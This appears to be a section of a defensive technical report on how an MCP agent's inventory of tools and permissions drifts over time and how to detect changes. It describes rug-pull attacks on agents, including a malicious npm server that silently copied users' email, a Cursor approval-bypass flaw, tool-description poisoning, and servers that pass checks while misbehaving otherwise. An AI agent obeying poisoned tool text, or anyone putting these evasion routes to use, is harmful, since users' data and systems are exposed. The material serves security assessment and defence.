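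The most detailed evidence on the speed of drift comes from the official MCP registry, where developers publish a short record for each server. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 observations of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time, and the observations covered 19,099 servers in total. To detect edits, Bharti stored two hashes for each server, one of the whole record and one of its description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes whenever the text does.

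On a typical day, 1.465% of the records changed. It is tempting to put this rate into the formula for repeated questioning of an agent, with days in place of runs. The share of records that change at least once in 30 days would then be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%

Bharti also measured this share directly, by taking the servers present on a given date and counting how many had changed 30 days later. The answer was 11.9%, a third of the prediction. The gap widens over longer periods:

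| Period | Predicted from the daily rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The 30-day figure is the most reliable, since three non-overlapping periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figure is much less reliable because the study was barely long enough to measure it.

#### Why compounding the daily rate fails

The formula assumes that a server that has not changed yet is as likely to change tomorrow as any other. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 servers and 15 of them change each day. If the 15 are chosen at random every day, about 36% of the servers will have changed after 30 days. But if all the changes happen to the same 50 servers, no more than 5% will have changed, even though the daily rate is still 1.5%. The formula overestimates the total in this case because most of the later changes affect servers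 that have already changed.

The real registry lies between these extremes. Among 18,748 servers that Bharti observed often enough to compare, 75.2% never changed. The other 4,652 accounted for all 15,805 changes, and the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of them. An average rate therefore describes few individual servers well. An assessor who applied it to the office agent would probably re-check a stable server too often, or one that changes often too rarely.

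New servers change most often. Bharti followed 5,594 of them from their first week in the registry to their tenth, and the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 servers per day. A map of an agent that relies on newly published servers is therefore likely to go out of date sooner.

The same kind of formula does work across different servers. If an agent uses five servers picked at random from the registry, and they change independently, the chance that at least one record changes within 30 days is 1 − (1 − 0.119)^5, or about 47%. So even if each server has a modest rate of change, something in a typical agent can still change every month or two.

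#### Descriptions

Most of these changes did not alter the description. Only 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days, and 6.9% within 89 days.

The 3.3% figure underestimates the work of keeping up with changes. It leaves out servers that arrived during the 30 days, and it counts a server once even if its description changed several times. Across the whole registry, Bharti counted 38.7 description changes a day in the last month of the study. The first version of the paper had used the 3.3% to estimate about 20 a day.

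#### Re-checking the servers that change most

Since a few servers account for most of the changes, an assessor might save work by re-checking only those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by how often their descriptions changed in the first 44 days, then checking which descriptions changed afterwards. A second test used the first 60 days.

Re-checking the top 5% would have caught 19.3% of the servers whose descriptions later changed in the first test and 21.5% in the second, about four times as many as re-checking a random 5%. These figures cover only servers that were in the registry when Bharti ranked them. About half the servers that changed were added later. With those included, the re-check would have caught only about 10% of the servers that changed.

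Past changes help to predict future ones, but few servers have any. Among servers present throughout the study, 13.8% of those whose descriptions changed in the first half changed again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. Only 5.0% had changed their description in the first 44 days. If the two rates applied to 1,000 typical servers, about 7 of the 50 with past changes would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change. Re-checking the 50 would therefore catch only a fifth of the changes, and the ranking doesn't distinguish among the other 950.

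#### What the registry study did not observe

Bharti observed registry descriptions of at most 100 characters, not live tool lists or behaviour. The registry's records do not contain the servers' tools or input schemas, so a developer can add tools to a server without updating its record, or edit the record without changing any tools. The share of tool lists that change in a month could therefore be higher or lower than 11.9%, and the 75.2% of servers with stable records still need checking.

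The study also covers only one registry. Bharti runs a commercial service that screens registry descriptions, but the main results come from public data that others can re-analyse.

That service also reports that 747 (4.0%) of its 18,543 current verdicts on servers applied to descriptions the registry no longer published, though outsiders cannot check the data. In 379 of those cases, the description was already out of date when the service judged it, because the service had read an old copy of the registry. A capability map built from a cached tool list could likewise be out of date on the day it is made.

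### How often the tools themselves change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers the tools that Bharti's data lacks. The researchers collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 each, and compared each server's first version with its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged.

The time between the first and latest versions varied, so this result is not a monthly rate. Many of the changes may also be minor, since rewritten tool descriptions were among the most common. But the result is still a good reason not to assume that a map of one version describes the next.

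Servers also tend to gain tools as they develop. Liu and colleagues found that the average number of tools, the number of parameters and the length of descriptions all rose from version to version. Bharti's data relies on the number of tools that developers advertise in their descriptions, and 248 of the 265 changes to that number were increases. An old map is therefore more likely to list too few tools than too many.

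In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used the registry's version history to measure changes in the descriptions, packages and network addresses that servers advertise. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. That share excludes servers with only one version, which makes it look far higher than Bharti's figures. Among all 21,643 servers in the registry at the time, it comes to about 21%.

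Kraishan found a silent change in 40.6% of the 8,900 servers, meaning that the server kept its identifiers but got a new description or a new host. These servers had nearly three times the odds of containing a serious security weakness. That does not show that silent changes cause weaknesses or indicate bad intent. Larger and older servers also had more weaknesses, and they may have had more opportunities to change. A pattern-based scanner reported the weaknesses, and only 56% of the findings in a hand-checked sample were correct.

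Operators can replace a remote server's code between published versions without the user installing anything, and neither study can show how often they do. Afsar found that the number of servers available only over the network rose by 70% between mid-July and late August 2026, compared with 26% for those that run only on the user's machine.

### Servers that disappear

A server can also disappear. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers and confirmed each one by completing the protocol's opening exchange. On 21 July 2026, he confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers.

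Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as preview versions of websites, servers that exist only while an automated test runs, and developers' laptops going on and off the network. Some of the 193 may therefore have come back online. The study covers only servers that anybody can reach over the internet, not those that run on the employee's own machine.

Compounding this figure would also be a mistake. If 41.6% of servers disappeared every three days, fewer than 1% would be left after a month. Liu and colleagues tested remote servers from a large hosting platform every week for 12 weeks, and the share that worked fell much more slowly, from 72.7% to 52.0%. The two studies covered different servers, but the contrast suggests that Padilla's population includes many very short-lived servers alongside a more stable group.

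Dangerous servers were less likely to disappear than others. Padilla had rated 41 of the 464 servers as critical, many because they let anyone run commands, and only 9 of the 41 (22%) were gone three days later. This gives an assessor no reason to expect the worst entries on a map to expire first.

The registry reflects almost none of this. Only 0.7% of servers had left it by the end of Bharti's study. A server's record can remain in the registry after the server stops working, so an assessor who checks only that the record is still there may keep that server on the map.

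A dead server usually makes a map overstate what the agent can do, which is fairly harmless. But if the office agent's `fetch_page` ran on a remote server whose owner gave up its web address, somebody else might register that address and receive the agent's calls. A temporary failure can make the map understate what the agent can do. If a server is offline when the assessor updates the map, the inventory may omit tools that come back the next day.

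### Changes after approval

Most drift is innocent, but a rug pull is a change that makes a tool harmful after a user has approved it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) explain in *ETDI* that MCP clients have typically asked for approval once, often based on a tool's name, and have not checked the full definition again before later calls. The provider can then change what the tool does without triggering another approval request.

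*MCP-38* lists several ways an attacker can change a tool or its server: replace the tool's description, redirect the server's address, add harmful code behind the same interface, or get a malicious update into a package the server depends on. The attacker can also make a series of small changes that each look harmless. Of these changes, only a replaced description is certain to show up in a new tool list.

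Registry data gives little idea of how common rug pulls are. Kraishan found that 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and treats such a move as the nearest visible equivalent of a rug pull. But a developer who changes hosting companies produces the same record as an attacker who takes over a server, so the figure shows only how often a rug pull could hide among ordinary changes.

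#### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. A developer unconnected to Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software, had copied the code of Postmark's MCP server and published it on the package repository npm as `postmark-mcp`.

The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September. The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi's software flagged the change, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates the company's report to 25 September. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi asked for an explanation, but this did not remove copies already installed.

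Users had, in effect, approved a package name. From its name, the package appeared to come from Postmark, but Postmark says it had not published its server on npm. The approval was not tied to a publisher or to a particular version's code, so users who had accepted an earlier version could receive the harmful one as a routine update.

Koi says that version 1.0.16 changed nothing else, so a new tool list would have looked the same. The release would have made a map false if it described the tool as "sends the email that the agent writes". An entry recording that the package could send any email to any address would have stayed true, because the theft needed no new permission. Entries about the limits of a tool's access can therefore stay accurate longer than entries about its behaviour.

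Accounts of the scale differ. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, says developers had come to rely on this one every day and were downloading it 1,500 times a week. It estimates that about 300 organisations were using the package, based on a guess that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and by its dates the harmful version came only two days after the first upload. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions were not much of a track record, although a user who looked only at the version number might have thought they were.

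#### The Cursor flaw

The second case is a flaw that researchers demonstrated, not a known theft. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists its MCP servers and the command that starts each one. When a user opened a project with a new server, Cursor asked once whether to trust the server. According to Check Point Research, Cursor tied the user's answer to the server's name, not to the command.

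Developers often share such a file with everyone on a project. A colleague, or an attacker who had gained a colleague's access, could add a harmless server, wait for others to approve it, and then replace its command. Check Point's report on the flaw, *CVE-2025-54136*, explains that the new command would run every time a victim opened the project, without a new approval request.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025 to Cursor's developers, who fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Any edit to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new request. The catalogue entry, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), followed on 1 August. On 4 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw.

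The entry has two severity ratings, 7.2 and 8.8 out of 10, which differ only in how much access they assume the attacker needs beforehand. In practice, the access needed depends on who can edit the shared project, which can also change after an assessor has recorded it.

Requesting `tools/list` again might not have shown the swap, since the replacement program could return the same list as the original. An inventory that included each server's start command would have shown it, because the command had changed.

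Cursor's fix would not necessarily have stopped the harmful version of `postmark-mcp`. If a configuration file names a package without specifying a version, npm can supply new code without any change to the file.

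## Detecting change and refreshing the map

An assessor who mapped the office agent last week needs to know which entries are still true. Repeating the whole assessment every day would take too long, so most methods look for signs of change and re-check only the entries that may be affected. The methods that take the least effort depend on servers reporting their own changes.

### Change notices

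When a server's tools change, it can send its clients a `notifications/tools/list_changed` notice, and they should then request the tool list again. In the July 2026 version of MCP, a client gets these notices only if it opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that names the kinds of notice it wants. The server replies with the kinds it agrees to send, according to Model Context Protocol. A mapping program should check this, because a server that doesn't support tool notices just leaves them out of the reply.

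If the connection to a local server breaks, the client has to subscribe again, since the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. The client should also request the tool list again, in case the tools changed while it was disconnected.

A malicious server can change a tool without sending a notice. Even a trustworthy server's notices cover only changes to the tool list, so they miss changes to a tool's code or credentials.

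The agent's host may also ignore the notice. A user of the command-line version of the code editor Cursor describes a test in the forum post *MCP*. A server started with one tool, added a second and sent the notice, but the second tool stayed unavailable until the user restarted the session. The user reported the same behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Code. The server added the second tool in response to a call, which the July revision forbids, but a client that ignores this notice would probably also ignore one about an ordinary update.

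Nobody from Cursor reports a fix in that discussion. The desktop editor responded to notices in older versions but stopped in version 3.12.17, as a Cursor employee acknowledges in another forum thread, *MCP server regression*. A user of version 3.17.8 later found that reconnecting did not remove tools the server had dropped, because Cursor kept their files on disk. As of early November 2026, the company had not announced a fix in the thread, and only a full restart reliably loaded a new list.

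If the host keeps using a stored tool list after the server's list changes, the model would still write calls from the old definitions. An assessor who queries only the server would get the correct list and miss this problem, so the map should record both the host's stored list and the server's current one.

### Expiry times

The July revision also requires servers to attach two caching fields to every tool list. `ttlMs` is how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat its stored copy as fresh. `cacheScope` indicates whether a shared cache may give the same copy to other users. McCaffrey (2026) proposed both fields in *TTL for List Results*, partly because many clients and servers have trouble keeping a notice stream open.

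Suppose the office agent's server sends a list with a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and adds a `delete_ticket` tool after two.

| Minute | Event | Client without notices | Client with notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The server sends the list | Stores the list | Stores the list |
| 2 | The server adds `delete_ticket` | Keeps the old list | Discards the old list and requests a new one |
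| 4 | The agent needs the list | Uses the old list | Uses the new list |
| 5 | The first list's lifetime ends | Does nothing yet | Already has the new list |
| 9 | The agent needs the list again | Requests a new list | Uses the new list if it is still fresh |

The client that receives no notices detects the new tool seven minutes after the change, although its list has a lifetime of only five minutes. A client normally checks whether its list has expired only when it needs the list, so the delay is longer if the client is idle.

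The server sets the lifetime as a hint and may change its tools before that time is up. A malicious server could set a lifetime of a year. McCaffrey considers the security risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint, but some clients follow it by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python client returns its stored list during the lifetime without contacting the server. A mapping program built on that client should turn the cache off, because otherwise it could request the list twice, get the same stored copy both times and report that nothing had changed.

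A fresh date on a list can mislead in other ways. *Caching* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, lets a client keep using an expired list if the server is unreachable. The pages of a long list also expire separately, so a client may combine a first page from 10:00 with a second from 10:04. An assessor who needs a consistent list has to request all the pages again from the beginning. And if a server wrongly labels a user-specific list as public, a shared cache could give the assessor a list that reflects another user's permissions.

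### Fingerprints of a definition

A new tool list reveals a change only if the assessor compares it with the old one. An easy way to do this is to hash each tool's definition when the company approves the tool, then hash the definition in each new list. If the hashes differ, the host can block the tool until someone has looked at the change.

The hash should cover everything the model receives, including the name, description, schema and hints. The program has to put these fields in a standard order before hashing them, or the server could trigger a false alarm just by sending them in a different order.

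Companies may have to add this check themselves. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of twelve agent frameworks and found no intentional defence against malicious tool descriptions in any of them.

A hash shows that a definition has changed, but not who wrote it. ETDI, the proposal by Bhatt and colleagues, adds signatures and version numbers. The provider signs each definition, including its list of required permissions, with a private key that only the provider holds. The client then follows these steps:

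1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is the same as before, it compares the hashes. A mismatch suggests tampering, so the client asks for approval again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks for approval of the new version.
5. If the version is older, the company's policy determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.
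6. After approval, it stores the version, permissions and hash for the next comparison.

The fifth step would help when an operator rolls back an update while an agent is working. For example, rolling back GitHub's server restores an older version that makes new repositories public by default.

Signatures might also have helped against `postmark-mcp`, the package that secretly copied its users' email. Its developer did not have Postmark's private key, so a client that required Postmark's signature would have rejected the package from the start. But if users had accepted the developer's own key, the signature would still have been valid when the package began copying email.

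Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible. They argue that it is secure but do not measure how many attacks it stops.

#### Does an unchanged hash mean an unchanged tool?

It is tempting to treat a matching hash as proof that a tool is still safe. The argument would go as follows:

1. If the hash is the same, the definition is the same.
2. If the definition is the same, the code is the same.
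3. If the code is the same, the tool behaves as it did before.

The first premise is true in practice, because a modern hash function almost never gives two different texts the same hash. But the hash must cover the whole definition. If it covered only the description, `post_comment` could gain an argument for attaching files without anyone noticing.

The second premise is false. The harmful version of `postmark-mcp` changed one line of code and nothing in its definition.

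ETDI lets a provider add a hash of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests its service accepts. Comparing hashes would reveal a new kind of request, but not a change to the code that handles an existing one. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose provider updates it to upload financial files without changing the version number. ETDI requires a new version for any change in functionality, but the provider writes and signs the definition, so a dishonest provider can leave it unchanged.

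For a tool that runs on the employee's machine, the assessor can avoid this problem by also hashing the package's files. Kraishan recommends that clients record this package hash and each remote server's host name when they first use a server, then alert the user if either changes. This catches a replaced package or a new host, but not new code on the same remote host, because the assessor has no files to hash there.

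The third premise is also false, because the code behind `run_tests` can stay the same while the tests it runs change every day. A matching hash therefore shows only that the model receives the same text as before. The check is still useful because it rules out malicious instructions added to the definition after approval.

### Comparing a tool's replies with earlier ones

To detect a change behind an unchanged definition, the assessor can call the tool and look at what it returns. *ProbeID* (October 2026) presents a method of the same name that does this with stored replies:

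1. When the company approves a tool, the program generates test inputs that fit its schema, such as extreme values and combinations of optional fields. It stores the tool's replies as a trusted reference.
2. Before a later use, it secretly picks some of these inputs and sends them to the tool again.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores the difference between each new reply and the stored one from 0 to 1.
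4. It accepts the tool if the average difference is below a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or another program has to decide.

The method can also pick out a trusted tool among impostors that have copied its description. It selects the candidate whose replies are closest to the reference, and abstains if the two closest candidates are too hard to tell apart.

#### How many test inputs are enough

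For the choice among several candidates, ignoring the option to abstain, the paper proves that the following number of test inputs is enough:

m > (2 / γ²) × log(2(n + k) / δ)

- **m** is the number of test inputs.
- **γ** (gamma) is the margin. Every impostor's expected difference from the reference must exceed the genuine tool's by at least this much.
- **n** is the number of tools in the registry and **k** the number of impostors added to it, so n + k is the largest possible number of candidates.
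- **δ** (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of choosing a wrong tool.
- **log** is the natural logarithm.

With a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and an acceptable error of 5%, the first factor is 2 / 0.25 = 8. The second is log(18 / 0.05) = log 360, or about 5.886. Their product is 47.1, so 48 test inputs are enough.

| Margin | Candidates | Test inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 48 |
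| 0.5 | 18 | 53 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,178 |

Doubling the number of candidates adds only five inputs, but halving the margin roughly quadruples the total. An attacker therefore gains much more by making one impostor that rarely misbehaves than by publishing more impostors. Every candidate also has to answer every input, so testing nine candidates on 48 inputs takes 432 calls.

The proof assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that the program draws the test inputs at random. If an update replaces `search_files` in place, the replacement is the only candidate, so the proof does not apply. The paper has a separate guarantee for this case. With the same margin, 30 inputs are enough for the program to refuse the replacement with at least 95% probability.

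#### What happened in an agent

The researchers tested the method on 16 benchmark tasks involving servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with impostors that had identical tool descriptions but sometimes returned wrong values. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it.

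With the check, the number of calls that returned a wrong value fell from 93 to 20, and the program refused another 102 calls. It never refused a genuine tool. The test covered only 16 tasks, and the 95% interval for the reduction in affected tasks is wide, from 12.5 to 62.5 percentage points. The benchmark scored every task as successful with or without the check, so a company that watched only this score would not have noticed the wrong values.

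The 20 remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs missed the change. One tool performed calculations on named tables of numbers, but its test inputs named tables that did not exist, so the genuine tool and the impostor returned the same error message. The other had only seven distinct test inputs, and none used a conversion that the impostor got wrong. Repeating the same inputs would not have helped with either tool.

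A check took 502 test calls on average. A simpler version, which only compared two replies for an exact match and used up to 32 inputs per tool, left 8 tasks affected. It made 8,412 test calls in total, against 126,428 for the full version. The researchers chose this setting after seeing earlier results, so it needs a fresh test, but the result suggests that tools with predictable replies may be checked with far fewer test calls.

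#### What happened with real servers

The researchers also sent the same test inputs to 59 tools on 16 public servers eleven times over eleven weeks. No server's recorded version changed, but the replies from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weather tools | Forecasts and readings | New weather data |
| 1 tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation | Nearly all its replies by day 55 | The online service behind it |
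| 3 file and reference tools | The wording of error messages | A reinstall that brought in a different version of a software library |

The three tools in the last row changed because their package accepts a range of versions of that library. A company that pins only the package's version can therefore still get different code when it reinstalls the package. To prevent this, it also has to pin the versions of everything the package depends on.

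None of the seven changes was evidence of malice, and none is known to have given a tool new capabilities. Most would be false alarms for a capability map, since a weather tool, for example, is supposed to return updated weather data. The study shows that pinning a version doesn't stop a tool's replies from changing, but it is weak evidence of how often a tool's real capabilities change.

The check also missed several changes. When the researchers applied the identical-reply version to the last set of results, it refused only three of the seven tools. Three of the four tools it accepted had only one test input each, which was too little evidence for a refusal.

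#### Changes that do not affect replies

ProbeID compares only what a tool returns. If `search_files` started sending every query to an outside server but returned the same documents as before, all the test replies would match. The same would be true of `postmark-mcp` if its confirmation messages didn't change. To detect this kind of theft, the assessor has to monitor the machine's network connections or limit which addresses the tool can contact, and neither is possible on somebody else's server.

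The program can also miss an altered tool that misbehaves only on rare inputs. If the tool misbehaves on 10% of inputs and the program tests 32 at random, there is a 97% chance that at least one shows the difference. If the tool misbehaves on only 1% of inputs, the chance falls to 28%. An attacker who can recognise the test inputs could return correct answers to those and misbehave the rest of the time.

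The trusted reference must also come from a tool that was benign when the company approved it. If a tool had been stealing data from the start, ProbeID would accept it as unchanged.

Most of the office agent's tools would be awkward to test like this. `read_mail`, `search_files` and `fetch_page` return different material as mail, documents and web pages change, and every test of `post_comment` would publish a comment. The company could set up a test mailbox, folder, web page and ticket, and restore them to the same state before each check. In one of the paper's experiments, a tool that added to a running total did not match its own reference until the researchers restarted it before each test.

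### Changes outside the tools

The methods so far examine a server or its tools. They would miss most changes to credentials, to the environment and to the agent's own connections, which need separate checks:

- The assessor can ask the mail service, drive and tracker what each token permits, if they provide this information, and compare the answers with the map.
- A hash of the host's settings file reveals a new server or a changed start command.
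- Rerunning the harmless program that tests the agent's boundary can reveal a new route to the internet or to files outside the project folder.

None of these would necessarily reveal a new bot in the tracker, so the assessor has to check the tracker's list of installed automations or ask whoever manages the tracker.

### The gap between check and use

A check shows what was true when it ran. If the assessor verifies a tool at 9:00 and it changes at 9:01, a call at 9:02 uses a version of the tool that nobody has verified. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

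Agents have the same problem with their own observations. An agent may read a file, plan a change, then overwrite an edit that somebody made in the meantime. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes two defences. The first uses a language model to label every ordered pair of tools in which one call checks something and the next relies on the result, then watches for those pairs while the agent runs. The second merges such a pair into one tool that performs both steps as a single operation, so the agent can't pause between them.

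*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the share of runs containing such a flaw fell from 12% to 8% with these defences and a rewritten prompt. The review also cites a study of ten browser agents in which web pages could change between the agent's plan and its action.

The office agent has a gap of this kind if the employee has to approve a branch before `run_tests` runs it. The tracker's bot could apply another patch after the approval, and the tool would then run code the employee had never seen. The company can close the gap by having the employee approve a commit, which is a fixed snapshot of the code, and letting the tool run only that commit.

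It can do something similar with local tools by verifying a package's files, storing them where the agent can't change them and running only that copy. With a remote server, there is always a gap between the check and the call, because the server can return the approved definition and then run different code a moment later. Checking more often reduces how long an ordinary update can go unnoticed, but it doesn't protect against a server designed to behave correctly only during checks.

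### The cost of asking for approval again

Detecting a change is useful only if somebody responds to it sensibly. A strict hash check triggers an approval request whenever a developer corrects a spelling mistake, and rewritten descriptions are among the most common changes to tools. Users who have accepted dozens of harmless updates may accept a harmful one without reading it.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that approval requests must balance security against convenience, but they do not measure how users respond. Their advice draws on research into Android permissions, which found that people make better choices when requests are clear and cause little friction.

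A company that automatically approved every new tool description that passed a scanner could let many attacks through. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious text patterns. It missed more than half of the attacks, rejecting 20 of 45 scenarios, and it also rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. The harm would depend on the model, because the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro.

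A better way to reduce the number of requests is to have one person review each change for the whole company. If 100 employees use the same server, its update then needs one decision instead of 100. The reviewer should see the old and new text side by side and check new tools, arguments and hosts first, because these can expand what the agent can do. Reworded text also needs review, since an attacker could hide an instruction in it.

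### When to run each check

The assessor can run a check before every call, whenever something changes, or on a schedule.

| Timing | Delay before detection | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every call | Very short | Grows with the agent's use | Too expensive for behavioural tests |
| On change | Very short if something reports the change | Low | Misses changes that nobody reports |
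| On a schedule | Half the interval on average | Predictable | The agent may use a changed tool before the next check |

Suppose the office agent makes 200 tool calls a day. Requesting a short tool list and comparing hashes before each call would add 200 requests a day, which most companies could handle. A full behavioural check before each call, at ProbeID's average of 502 requests per check, would add about 100,000. Running the full check on each of the five tools once a night would take about 2,500. Nightly checks would detect a change after 12 hours on average, and weekly checks after three and a half days.

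Checking the system whenever it changes works best when the company controls the changes. If the company pins the versions of its local packages and their dependencies, new code arrives only when somebody decides to install it, and that person can update the map first. With `postmark-mcp`, a nightly comparison of package hashes would have flagged the harmful version by the next morning, after some email had already leaked. Pinning the package would have kept the harmful version out until somebody chose to update.

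The office agent could reasonably compare tool definitions before every call and package files before every update. Behavioural and boundary tests could run every night, along with checks of token permissions and settings. Remote servers need more frequent checks because the company can't control their updates, and so do newly published servers because they change most often. Programs that check on a schedule should vary their timing slightly and wait longer after each failure, as the Model Context Protocol requires of clients that poll, so that they don't all contact a server at once.

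Each entry in the map should carry the date of its last successful check. If a server doesn't respond, the assessor should keep its entries and mark them as unconfirmed, since the server may come back. When a check finds a change, everything that depends on the old entry also needs review. A new argument for `post_comment`, for example, could affect the list of reachable actions, the risk ratings and the test results.

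The table shows which changes each method can detect, assuming the assessor has kept the earlier results for comparison.

| Method | Tools added or removed | New description or schema | New behaviour, same description | Credentials | Environment | The agent's connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change notice | If the server sends it | If the server sends it | No | Rarely | No | No |
| New list after expiry | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | No | No |
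| Hash of each definition | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Signed, versioned definition | Yes | Yes, and who signed it | Only if the provider declares it | Only if the provider declares it | No | No |
| Package hash and recorded host | Only that the code or host changed | Only that the code or host changed | New local code or a new host | No | No | No |
| Behavioural test | No | No | If it affects the test replies | If it affects the test replies | If it affects the test replies | No |
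| Token permissions | No | No | No | Yes, if the service reports them | No | No |
| Hash of the host's settings | No | No | Only if the start command or address changed | No | Only for limits set there | Yes |
| Boundary test | No | No | No | Only for access it tries | Only for limits it tries | No |
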